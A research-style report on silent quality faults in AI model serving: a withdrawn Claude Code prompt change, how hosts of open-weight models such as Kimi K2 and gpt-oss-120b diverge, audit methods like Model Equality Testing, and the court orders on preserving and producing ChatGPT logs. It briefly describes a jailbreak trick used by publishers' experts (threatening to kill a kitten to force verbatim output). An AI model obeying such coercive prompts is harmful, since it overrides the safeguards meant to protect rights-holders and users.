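On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and most final answers to 100 words. Weeks of testing had found no harm. The company later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. InfoQ (2026) noted that the original tests were too narrow to detect a loss of that size. Anthropic now promises to run broad tests on every change to this prompt and to have more of its staff use the public version of the tool.

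### What customers could find out

In 2025, customers relied largely on Anthropic's notices to learn of faults. An early notice covered faults in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours, according to Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) disclosed the routing fault on 9 September, 35 days after it began. That notice said the fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, and did not give the 16% peak or the share of Claude Code users affected. It did not list Bedrock or Vertex AI among the affected services.

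A customer could hardly have measured the routing fault. Suppose a bank asks Claude the same 200 test questions every day, and Claude usually answers about 190 correctly, though chance moves the score by about three. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, only one or two questions a day would reach the wrong server, and the score would look normal even if Claude got them all wrong. At Bedrock's peak rate, about one question would be misrouted every three days. Comparing several hosts, as testers do with open-weight models, would also be unlikely to reveal errors this rare. Stray Thai characters were easier to find, but only for a customer that had saved Claude's answers.

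Customers had more records to examine in 2026, because Claude Code runs on their own machines and stores a transcript of each session there. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) draws on 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ credits an audit with the same totals to Stella Laurenzo. In the session files, Claude read 6.6 files per edit from 30 January to 12 February and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. Between those periods, the share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

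These figures are good evidence that Claude's behaviour changed, but weaker evidence of why. Much of the decline came in February, before any of the changes in Anthropic's account. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, pointed to another change on 9 February, when the newly released Opus 4.6 began setting the length of its own reasoning. Claude also wrote the analysis itself, and the user had gone from at most three simultaneous sessions in February to sometimes ten or more in early March.

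The transcripts also lacked the model's reasoning, which was the evidence that mattered most to the argument. The analysis attributed the decline to shallower reasoning and linked it to a setting that hid the reasoning. Cherny replied that this setting affected only the display, and that the missing text had probably skewed the results. An outsider cannot easily check this. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna reports that he looked for the reasoning in his own logs and found an encrypted block to which only Anthropic has the key.

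Claude Code sends the effort level and the instruction to discard old reasoning from the user's machine to the API, so a customer who recorded that traffic could in principle have found both settings, though few would have known to look. Anthropic initially failed to reproduce the problems, and Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by its response. Anthropic later credited users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. Claude Code users on Bedrock and Vertex AI have to turn on the feedback command before they can send such a report from the tool.

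Customers can also lose their own records, because Claude Code deletes local transcripts after 30 days unless the user changes the setting. The customer who wrote the analysis had lost most of his detailed logs from January, the last month he was fully satisfied with Claude's work, and said Claude had deleted them.

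## Open-weight models run by outside hosts

Any company can run an open-weight model with its own software and sell access under the model's name. Customers then choose among hosts mainly by price and speed, although the answers can differ too. The model's developer is less able to find and repair faults in the hosts' software than Anthropic was when Claude was served badly in 2025. Anthropic could eventually fix those faults because it had written most of the software involved.

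### Why the same weights give different answers

A host can save money by quantizing the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each and half that at 8 bits, so the host needs fewer chips. But quantizing also rounds the weights. Four bits can represent only 16 values, and if those ran from −0.75 to 0.75 in steps of 0.1, weights of 0.32 and 0.37 would both become 0.35. Real methods choose the steps separately for small blocks of weights, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

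Other differences come from the serving program, the core of the inference software. Many hosts use vLLM or SGLang, both open source, and an outdated version may not support every feature of a new model. The program also needs the right chat template, which turns a conversation into a single stream of text with markers for where each message begins. A model learns one template in training, and if the host uses a different one, the model may confuse the system prompt with the user's message or call a tool in a form that the host's software can't read.

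Some hosts set a shorter context window than the model supports, or cap the length of its output. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing first, so a low cap can stop it before it answers. Hosts and customers also choose unsuitable sampling settings. A host may run a different model under the advertised name, perhaps a smaller and cheaper one, or a backup while the advertised model is overloaded.

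All of this can happen without an error message. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) observe that AI systems degrade silently, and that the usual monitoring of speed and error rates cannot trace a change in behaviour to its cause.

### Tool calls at Kimi K2's hosts

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI designed for agents, which use tools such as search engines and databases. To call a tool, the model writes a short block of structured text that the host's software parses. After many complaints about failed calls, Moonshot built the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a test that sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service.

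The test first measures whether the host's model calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's does:

F1 = 2 × (requests on which both call a tool) / (host's tool calls + Moonshot's tool calls)

If Moonshot's service called a tool on 1,000 requests and the host's service called one on 900, with 750 requests in common, F1 would be 1,500/1,900, or 79%. Even a perfect host would not reach 100%, because the model's output is partly random. Moonshot's own service, tested repeatedly on the September 2025 version of K2, averaged 84% and once fell to 82.7%. The company therefore accepts scores above 80% for that version and above 73% for the later K2 Thinking.

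The test also measures how many of the host's calls have the required format. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

| Host or program | Agreement on when to call a tool, K2 (September) | Correct format, K2 (September) | Correct format, K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | At least 80% | 100% | 86.9% |
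| Chutes | At least 80% | 96.7% | 83.0% |
| vLLM, run directly | At least 80% | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang, run directly | At least 80% | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| Together | At least 80% | 72.0% | 84.6% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% | Not listed |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% | Not listed |

Together's service made 1,266 tool calls with the September version, and 355 of them had the wrong format. If such errors were independent, an agent would make ten calls in a row without one only about 4% of the time.

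Low numerical precision is probably not the main reason for these errors. Four hosts, including Together, scored about 72%, close to the results for vLLM and SGLang on their own, so these hosts may have done little more than install a standard program. Moonshot advises hosts to add guided encoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format. This fixes the format but does not improve the model's decisions. Every call from Groq's service had the correct format, yet Groq fell well short of the threshold for calling tools at the right moment.

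Moonshot's service also ran software, separate from the weights, that corrected the labels of earlier tool calls before passing the conversation to K2. These labels should follow a particular pattern, and the software rewrote any that didn't. A host without this step could feed K2 malformed labels, which might cause it to produce calls that the software couldn't parse. Even people who work on the serving programs found it hard to match Moonshot's record. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt in which the first run did far worse.

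The test may understate the differences customers see in practice. OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many hosts, found in *Provider Variance* that real tool use varied significantly more between hosts than standard benchmarks suggested. It published only a sample of the data because it wanted to work with the hosts first.

### gpt-oss-120b from 2025 to 2026

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, soon tested each host's version 32 times on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) at high reasoning effort. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the median scores, which ranged from 93.3% (28 of 30 questions) at six hosts to 36.7% (11 of 30) at CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of open models.

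Microsoft Azure scored 80% because it was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every customer who asked for high effort got medium. A Microsoft employee confirmed this after the company fixed the problem, and Azure's score rose to 93.3%. Amazon had not explained its own low score when Willison wrote.

Artificial Analysis now makes such comparisons regularly. In August 2026 it announced an index that gives each host's accuracy as a percentage of a reference score, which the firm obtains by running the official weights on its own machines as the developer recommends (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The index gives equal weight to 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 hard academic questions and 25 questions about long documents. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the firm repeats each test between 3 and 25 times and calculates a 95% confidence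 interval to separate real differences from chance.

The last column below comes from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* and is not on the same scale as the exam scores.

| Host of gpt-oss-120b | AIME, first results, August 2025 | AIME, 20 August 2025 | Accuracy index, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
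| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% | 78% |

A host can score above 100% because its runs and the reference runs both vary by chance. Ten of the 15 hosts in the late 2026 results scored 97% or more. Bedrock had risen from near the bottom to the top, while Together had dropped from joint first to second from last, so an old ranking is a poor guide to a host's current service.

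A host's score for one model is a poor guide to its score for another. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, all 11 hosts scored between 95% and 101% on Kimi K3, a Moonshot model from July 2026, with Together at 101%. Scores varied more for GLM-5.2, by the Chinese developer Z AI. According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, nine of the 11 hosts with scores reached at least 93%, but Scaleway scored 75% and DeepInfra, which had scored 98% on gpt-oss-120b, scored 73%.

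Most of the causes that Artificial Analysis gives are settings. Hosts of GLM-5.2 with the tightest output limits scored half the reference or less on the academic questions. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b produced far less reasoning than others at the same requested effort, and some scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference. The index can hide a low tool-calling score. A host that scored 22% on tool calling but matched the reference on the other two tests would get about 86% overall, which might look acceptable to a company that needs the model mainly to call tools.

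### Comparing samples of answers

Benchmarks measure how good a host's answers are, but two models can have the same score and behave differently. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test for whether a host is serving the expected model at all. An auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the host and from the reference weights, with the same sampling settings. The test estimates how far apart the two sets are with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a single prompt, it is:

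MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

P is the probability distribution of answers from the reference weights, and Q is the distribution of the host's answers. The answers y and y′ are two independent draws from P, while z and z′ are two from Q. The function k, called a kernel, scores how similar two answers are, and E means the average over all such pairs. The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. If P and Q are identical, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. The MMD is positive if answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source. The test averages the MMD over all the prompts in a set.

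Suppose a user asks why a shop declined a card, and every answer is three tokens long. The reference weights produce "card has expired" twice and "card was blocked" once. The host returns "card was blocked" three times. A pair of identical answers scores 3, and a pair of different answers scores 1 because they share only "card".

- The three pairs of reference answers average (3 + 1 + 1)/3, or 1.67.
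- The three pairs of host answers average 3.
- The nine mixed pairs average (6 × 1 + 3 × 3)/9, or 1.67.

The estimated MMD is 1.67 + 3 − 2 × 1.67, or 1.33. To judge whether that is large, the auditor can shuffle the six answers into two new groups of three and recalculate the MMD. There are 20 ways to choose the first group, and 8 of them give 1.33. If the two sources were the same, a result this large would occur 40% of the time, so these six answers don't show that the sources differ. With 60 answers in the same proportions, a random shuffle would produce a gap this large only about once in 70 million tries.

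In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration, such as quantization or a hidden watermark, about three-quarters of the time. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each consisting of one Llama model at one host, across nine hosts in summer 2024. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at both 32 and 16 bits and flagged the 11 that differed from both. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so chance alone would rarely flag even one. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

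A flagged endpoint may still give good answers. Distance from the reference correlated only moderately with the difference in accuracy on a coding test, and the method doesn't reveal what the host changed. Percy Liang, a co-author of the paper, co-founded Together, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no host, including Together, saw the results before publication.

### Hosts that try to evade an audit

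A host that replaced a model to save money might also try to hide the substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several detection methods work when a host does this.

| Method | What the auditor needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model who it is | Text answers | The host adds a system prompt with a false name; models rarely know their own size or precision |
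| Program trained to recognise each model's style | Text answers and samples from each model | The host runs the same model at lower precision |
| Benchmarks | Text answers and known scores | The loss is small, or the host recognises the questions and sends them to the right model |
| Model Equality Testing | Text answers, sampling settings and reference samples | The host replaces the model on only some requests |
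| Comparing token probabilities | The weights, and a host that returns the probabilities | The host withholds them, or its hardware and software shift them |
| Cryptographic proof | A host that generates a proof with each answer | The model is large, which makes proofs too slow |

In earlier work, programs that recognise style were about 98% accurate at distinguishing unrelated models. When Cai and colleagues used them to distinguish a model from its quantized version, accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing. Model Equality Testing did better on larger models, provided the host used the quantized version for every request. When the host used it for only 20% of requests, the test was no better than chance.

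Token probabilities give much more information than text, because a small change to the weights shifts them even when the text stays the same. But the host decides whether to provide them. In March 2025, Bedrock and Nebius returned none, and Together returned only the probability of the chosen token. Auditors can't use this method on a closed model such as Claude, because it requires a copy of the weights.

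A host could in principle use cryptography to prove that it ran particular weights on a particular prompt, but this can be slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Hardware attestation is far faster. Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of under 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. Both approaches need the host's cooperation.

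More recent studies examine services that resell access to other companies' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested these "shadow APIs" with Model Equality Testing and a fingerprinting tool. At one service, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini both gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed statistically from those of OpenAI's official models. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

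*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses partial substitution. It builds a fingerprint of the claimed model from a reference service, then estimates what share of requests the reseller sends elsewhere. Its main benchmark used 16 models from 10 families. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a test of reasoning effort that needs no reference model. This test would be suitable for detecting a fault like Azure's in 2025.

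### Allowing for random variation

Outside hosts are harder to check because the same weights can give different answers. Cai and colleagues found that even at temperature zero, the hosts' answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of two models on 100 prompts.

Rounding is part of the reason the same weights can produce different outputs. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each small number is lost in rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Chips perform many such additions for every token, and the order of the additions can depend on the hardware, the software and how many requests the host is processing together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and every later token may then differ.

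An auditor therefore has to measure how much an honest host's results vary and flag only what falls outside that range. Moonshot, for example, ran its own service repeatedly and set the threshold at 80%, a little below its lowest result. An auditor can apply the same approach to token probabilities by running the host's answer through a reference copy of the weights and allowing small differences in each token's probability.

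A wider allowance makes it easier for a host to conceal slight quantization, but it reduces false accusations against honest hosts whose chips or software differ from the auditor's. Cai and colleagues noted large distances between copies of the same model even at reputable hosts, and concluded that no software method could reliably catch a host determined to cheat. These methods are more useful for finding mistakes, which hosts have no reason to hide.

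### When lower precision is acceptable

Hosts can reasonably argue that many customers would accept slightly altered weights at a lower price. In tests by Cai and colleagues, reducing the weights of Llama 3 70B to 8 bits each lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 78.2% to 77.8%, and left its score on a set of hard mathematics problems at about 35.6%. The mathematics score of the smaller Llama 3 8B fell more, from 20.4% to 15.2%.

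Low precision may also be what the developer intended. Artificial Analysis runs its reference copies of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3 with most of their weights in a 4-bit format because the developers released them that way, so a host that does the same has not lowered the models' precision.

The argument is weaker when the host doesn't disclose optimisations that could change the answers. Of the nine hosts that Gao and colleagues examined in 2024, only two disclosed any. Fireworks mentioned reusing stored answers for similar requests, and Together mentioned quantization. Together's endpoints still passed every test.

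Customers can't tell from a label such as "4-bit" how good a service's answers will be. Artificial Analysis gives that label to the GLM-5.2 services of both Nebius and DeepInfra, which scored 100% and 73% respectively. CompactifAI advertised that its compressed models "retain original accuracy", but its service answered barely a third of the AIME questions correctly. A useful disclosure would give the measured accuracy of the exact service on sale, its precision, and any limits on context or output.

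A model that scores well in mathematics on a new host may still have weaker safeguards there. Durner ran security evaluations of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, on two combinations of chip and serving program, and the results sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more. A developer's safety tests may therefore not apply when another company hosts the model.

### The developer's name on someone else's service

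A customer whose agent keeps failing may blame Kimi K2 rather than the host running it. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2, says in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that the more hosts run open weights, "the less controllable the quality becomes". It worries that users will lose trust in open models if they can't tell a weak model from a badly run one. A signature on the weights file could prove that a host downloaded the right weights, but not that it ran them properly.

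Moonshot can help hosts run its models well and make poor hosting easier to spot. With Kimi K2.6 in 2026, it released a broader verifier that also checks sampling settings, image handling and long answers. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, so few customers will do it themselves. The company also gives hosts early access to new models, works on fixes with the teams behind vLLM and SGLang, and plans a public leaderboard. These efforts may have helped Kimi K3's hosts, which all scored within a few points of the reference, but hosts and serving programs had also had another year to improve.

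OpenAI took a similar approach with gpt-oss. In August 2025, Romain Huet of OpenAI confirmed that performance and correctness could vary a bit between hosts (Liang, 2025, *GPT-OSS Provider Evaluation*). The company also published a compatibility test that hosts could run to check how they handled tool calls, among other things.

A developer that grades hosts may also be competing with them. Moonshot sells access to its own models, uses its own service as the standard for other hosts, and links to that service in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, a newsletter about the test. It has published the testing program and half of the 4,000 requests, so hosts can check much of the work. Keeping the other half unpublished makes it harder to tune a service to the test. It is better still to use an independent reference, as Artificial Analysis did when it compared Kimi K3's hosts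 with its own copy of the weights. Moonshot's service scored 100% in that comparison, one point below Together and Parasail.

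## The court order to keep ChatGPT logs

In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted, because news publishers wanted them as evidence.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in December 2023. The Daily News, several of its sister papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting and others filed similar suits, which the same court is handling together. The publishers claim that OpenAI copied millions of their articles to train its models. They also claim that ChatGPT reproduces articles for people who have not paid to read them. The best evidence for that would be users' conversations with ChatGPT.

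### From a refusal to an order

In US courts, a company facing a lawsuit must suspend its routine deletion of relevant records, even without a court order. Lawyers call this a litigation hold, or legal hold. OpenAI and the plaintiffs disagreed about how far this duty went for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI kept most ChatGPT conversations, but it erased "Temporary Chat" conversations and chats that users had deleted within 30 days. It also removed API logs after 30 days.

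The publishers asked the court in January 2025 to stop these deletions. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, refused to require "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could set the deleted chats aside or anonymise them. By May she still had no clear answer, and the publishers had submitted figures suggesting that the deletions were significant.

On 13 May, Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ..." (*Order*, 2025). This included chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete. OpenAI (2025) asked her to reconsider, complaining that it had not had a chance to answer the publishers' latest letter. It also said it had told the Times's lawyers about its deletion rules in February 2024, about ten months before they objected.

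### Whether the deleted chats were different

OpenAI mainly argued that keeping a few more conversations would add nothing, because it already held tens of billions. Nobody could read them all, it said, so the publishers would have to work from a sample anyway.

That is true only if users' reasons for deleting chats have nothing to do with the lawsuit. In a second *Order* (2025), on 16 May, Wang repeated an example she had given in January of a user who finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT, hears about the case and asks OpenAI to delete everything.

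Suppose 100 out of a million conversations reproduce an article, and users delete 10% of all conversations. If they delete at random, 90 of the remaining 900,000 reproduce an article, which is still 100 per million. But if users delete half of the conversations that reproduce an article, only 50 remain, or about 56 per million. A larger sample of the remaining conversations would not correct this error.

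In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) replied that the publishers had no evidence that anyone deleted chats to hide what they had done, and had not even shown that ordinary users could get articles out of ChatGPT. It said the publishers' experts had resorted to tricks, such as threatening to murder a kitten unless the model completed an article word for word. OpenAI argued that this speculation did not justify months of engineering work or compromising the privacy of people who had confided in ChatGPT about their families, health and businesses.

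The publishers' theory was a guess, but nobody could test it without some of the deleted chats, which was a good reason to keep at least a sample of them. At a hearing on 27 May, Wang endorsed OpenAI's proposal for comparing deleted conversations with retained ones, but left her order in place. She assured the company that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported.

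OpenAI later ran a comparison, which the publishers describe in a joint court filing (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The results are blacked out in the public version.

### Who lost control over deletion

In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, explained which customers the order affected.

| OpenAI service | Normal rule on deletion | Covered by the order |
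|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | User decides; OpenAI purges deleted chats within 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Each user decides; same 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Customer's administrators decide; same 30 days | No |
| API | OpenAI removes its logs after 30 days | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | OpenAI stores no prompts or answers | No |

The order did not affect customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had not stored their conversations, and a court cannot recover what was never stored. Wang had ordered the company to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted, but she had not required it to log conversations it didn't already store.

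Although logs of Enterprise conversations existed, Wang confirmed on 27 May that her order did not cover them. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI has said that it does not have "possession, custody, or control" of these logs, which is the legal test for what a party must hand over. But OpenAI's policy describes removing deleted Enterprise chats from "our systems", so its position seems to rest on the customer's right to decide what happens to the logs, regardless of where they are stored.

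Ordinary API customers had no such protection. OpenAI gave the example of legal research services, which rely on its retention rules when dealing with their own clients. Suppose a bank had built its assistant on the API and promised account holders that OpenAI would delete their questions within 30 days, but left out OpenAI's exception for legal requirements. From 13 May that promise would have been false. A court now decided how long OpenAI kept the questions, and the bank had no say because it was not a party to the case.

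The reason for the order also applies poorly to the API. API customers cannot ask OpenAI to delete particular logs, so they could not have hidden anything by deleting them. OpenAI made this point, but Wang kept the API logs under the order.

Jason Bramble, the president of Spark Innovations, asked to intervene in the case on 16 May to object to the order, Law360 reported. The court denied the motion on procedural grounds. Willison thought paying API customers might move to companies whose retention promises a court had not overridden. Moving would have helped for the time being, but a court could issue a similar order to another company that stored logs.

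Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, questioned OpenAI's appeal to privacy, arguing in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that the company would not collect so much data if it really cared about privacy. OpenAI stores chats partly so that users can return to them, which many people want. In November 2025 the company said it was developing encryption on users' devices that would prevent even OpenAI from reading their messages. A court could still order the company to keep such messages, but OpenAI could hand over only unreadable text.

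### How the duty ended

The publishers and OpenAI agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted ChatGPT logs. The Southern District of New York approved the agreement on 9 October 2025, with effect from 26 September, in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

OpenAI could then return to its usual retention rules for most new conversations, but it had to keep most of what it had already saved. The agreement exempted data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The order had previously covered users there, although European law gives people a right to have personal data erased in many circumstances. OpenAI also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to about 90 domains that the publishers had listed, many of them small news sites.

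So a chat that a user in Ohio deleted in June 2025 was still stored in October. Lightcap's page, updated that month, says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored data and that OpenAI will not give it to the Times or the court "at this time", but users cannot verify either claim.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers wanted to read the logs, which is a greater intrusion than having OpenAI keep them. They first asked for 1.4 billion conversations and later for 120 million. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, which the publishers accepted as a first step. The sample left out deleted and temporary chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, so it could not show whether deletion had hidden evidence.

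In October 2025 OpenAI changed its mind about handing over the whole sample and proposed to search the 20 million conversations itself, giving the publishers only those that might contain their work. In a letter of 14 November, OpenAI (2025) described one method, n-gram matching, which looks for short runs of words that also appear in an article. The proposal would have kept the conversations of the great majority of users in the sample from the publishers.

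Earlier that month, Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. According to the National Law Review, she reasoned that even conversations containing none of the publishers' work were relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission. A count of copied articles also means little without the number of conversations searched. And if OpenAI ran the search, the publishers would have to trust its choice of search terms.

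To protect users' privacy, Wang relied on de-identification and a protective order, which limits what the parties may do with confidential evidence. OpenAI had not explained why these protections were inadequate, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI says that Wang also relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case. It objected that a competitor's decision should not determine what happens to OpenAI users' chats.

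Stein affirmed the ruling on 5 January 2026 (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*). OpenAI had compared its users to people in an earlier wiretap case. Stein found the users' privacy interest weaker because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of obtaining evidence. His reasoning would be harder to apply to users who had deleted their chats, but the sample excluded deleted chats.

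### What de-identification leaves exposed

De-identification removes or masks details that point to a particular person, such as names, addresses and passwords. Suppose a user wrote: "I'm Ana Petrov of 12 Mill Lane, the only vet on the island. Can I dismiss my receptionist during her chemotherapy?" Software can easily remove the name and address. But anyone who knows the island can still identify the vet, and probably the receptionist, who never used ChatGPT. Removing the job and the illness would protect them both, but the question would make little sense.

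Long conversations give a reader more such clues to combine. OpenAI warned that its logs often run to more than 5,000 words, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI first delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, after adding extra layers to an AI redaction tool. It contained more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, about a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers complain that even this version masks some of their names and web addresses, which makes it harder to search for their articles.

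Anderson Kill points out that it is unclear how many personal details remain. Users therefore depend heavily on the limits on access. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) said that the Times's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would be able to read the conversations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls designed to stop them from copying or printing anything not directly relevant to the case.

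### Another 88 million logs

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. She told the parties to agree on how to de-identify them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that the logs came from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop the model from reproducing protected works. They may therefore give a better idea of what the model produced without the filter.

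The publishers asked for sanctions on 9 July. They accuse OpenAI of telling the court for two years that it could not search its logs for their articles when it had already built tools to do so. They also say that OpenAI had de-identified the 78 million conversations by June 2023, long before it described de-identifying 20 million as a major task. OpenAI told them in May 2026 that this collection had been available for inspection since April 2025.

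The most serious accusation concerning the preservation order is that OpenAI kept deleting logs while it was in force. The publishers say that this deletion removed more than a million conversations selected for the sample and that OpenAI substituted others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The missing conversations became known only when OpenAI had to produce the sample. In February 2026, Wang referred to "an ongoing issue about how and whether my May 13 order was complied with".

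The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that ChatGPT reproduced their work on a substantial scale. OpenAI responded on 14 August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were attacking routine practices, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026). OpenAI had earlier denied in a sworn statement that it deleted any data in response to the lawsuit. Much of the testimony is blacked out in the public filings, so outsiders cannot judge who is right.

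Microsoft has its own logs from Copilot, its AI assistant. It agreed to share 8.1 million of them, but in January 2026 the publishers complained that it would not give an exact date for doing so. The publishers did not ask for sanctions against Microsoft in July, according to The New York Times (2026).

### The case in late 2026

Both sides have asked Stein to decide important parts of the case without a trial. He had not ruled as of 2 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

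OpenAI has also used the logs as evidence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that, in a brief of 23 October, the company said its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations. OpenAI could not have given that rate if the court had let it hand over only the relevant chats and nobody had counted the rest. Its use of the sample suggests that the court had not yet barred it from doing so.

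Twenty-four reproductions in 20 million conversations is a rate of 1.2 per million. At that rate, 20 billion conversations would contain about 24,000 reproductions, so one side can cite the low rate and the other the large total. The replaced conversations could change the result, but probably not its order of magnitude. If the roughly 1.7 million missing conversations had reproduced articles ten times as often as the rest, the original sample would have contained about 43 cases.

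The publishers' stronger complaint is that the substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web to answer a question. A count of word-for-word copies would also miss an answer that paraphrased an article closely enough that the user wouldn't bother to read it.

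## Who keeps the logs of Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models

The 2025 order to keep ChatGPT logs did not cover API customers with zero data retention. In 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models. Since 9 June 2026, it has required every prompt and answer to be stored for 30 days "on every platform where these models are offered", according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Either Anthropic or a cloud company keeps these logs, depending on how the customer accesses the model.

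The rule first covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. AWS explained at the launch that Claude Opus 4.8 answers requests to Fable 5 that look harmful and concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health. Mythos 5 has no such limits, and only a small group of vetted customers can use it. Anthropic thinks the safeguards make Fable 5 fit for general sale but still wants to look for patterns of misuse. By 9 November, Anthropic had extended the rule to versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models, according to its *Covered Models*.

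The rule affected organisations that had negotiated zero data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned them that using one of these models voids such an agreement for the traffic sent to that model. People with consumer accounts saw no change, since Anthropic already kept their conversations.

### Where the logs are and who can read them

| Route to the model | Who handles the stored content | Whose staff may read it |
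|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API, or Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
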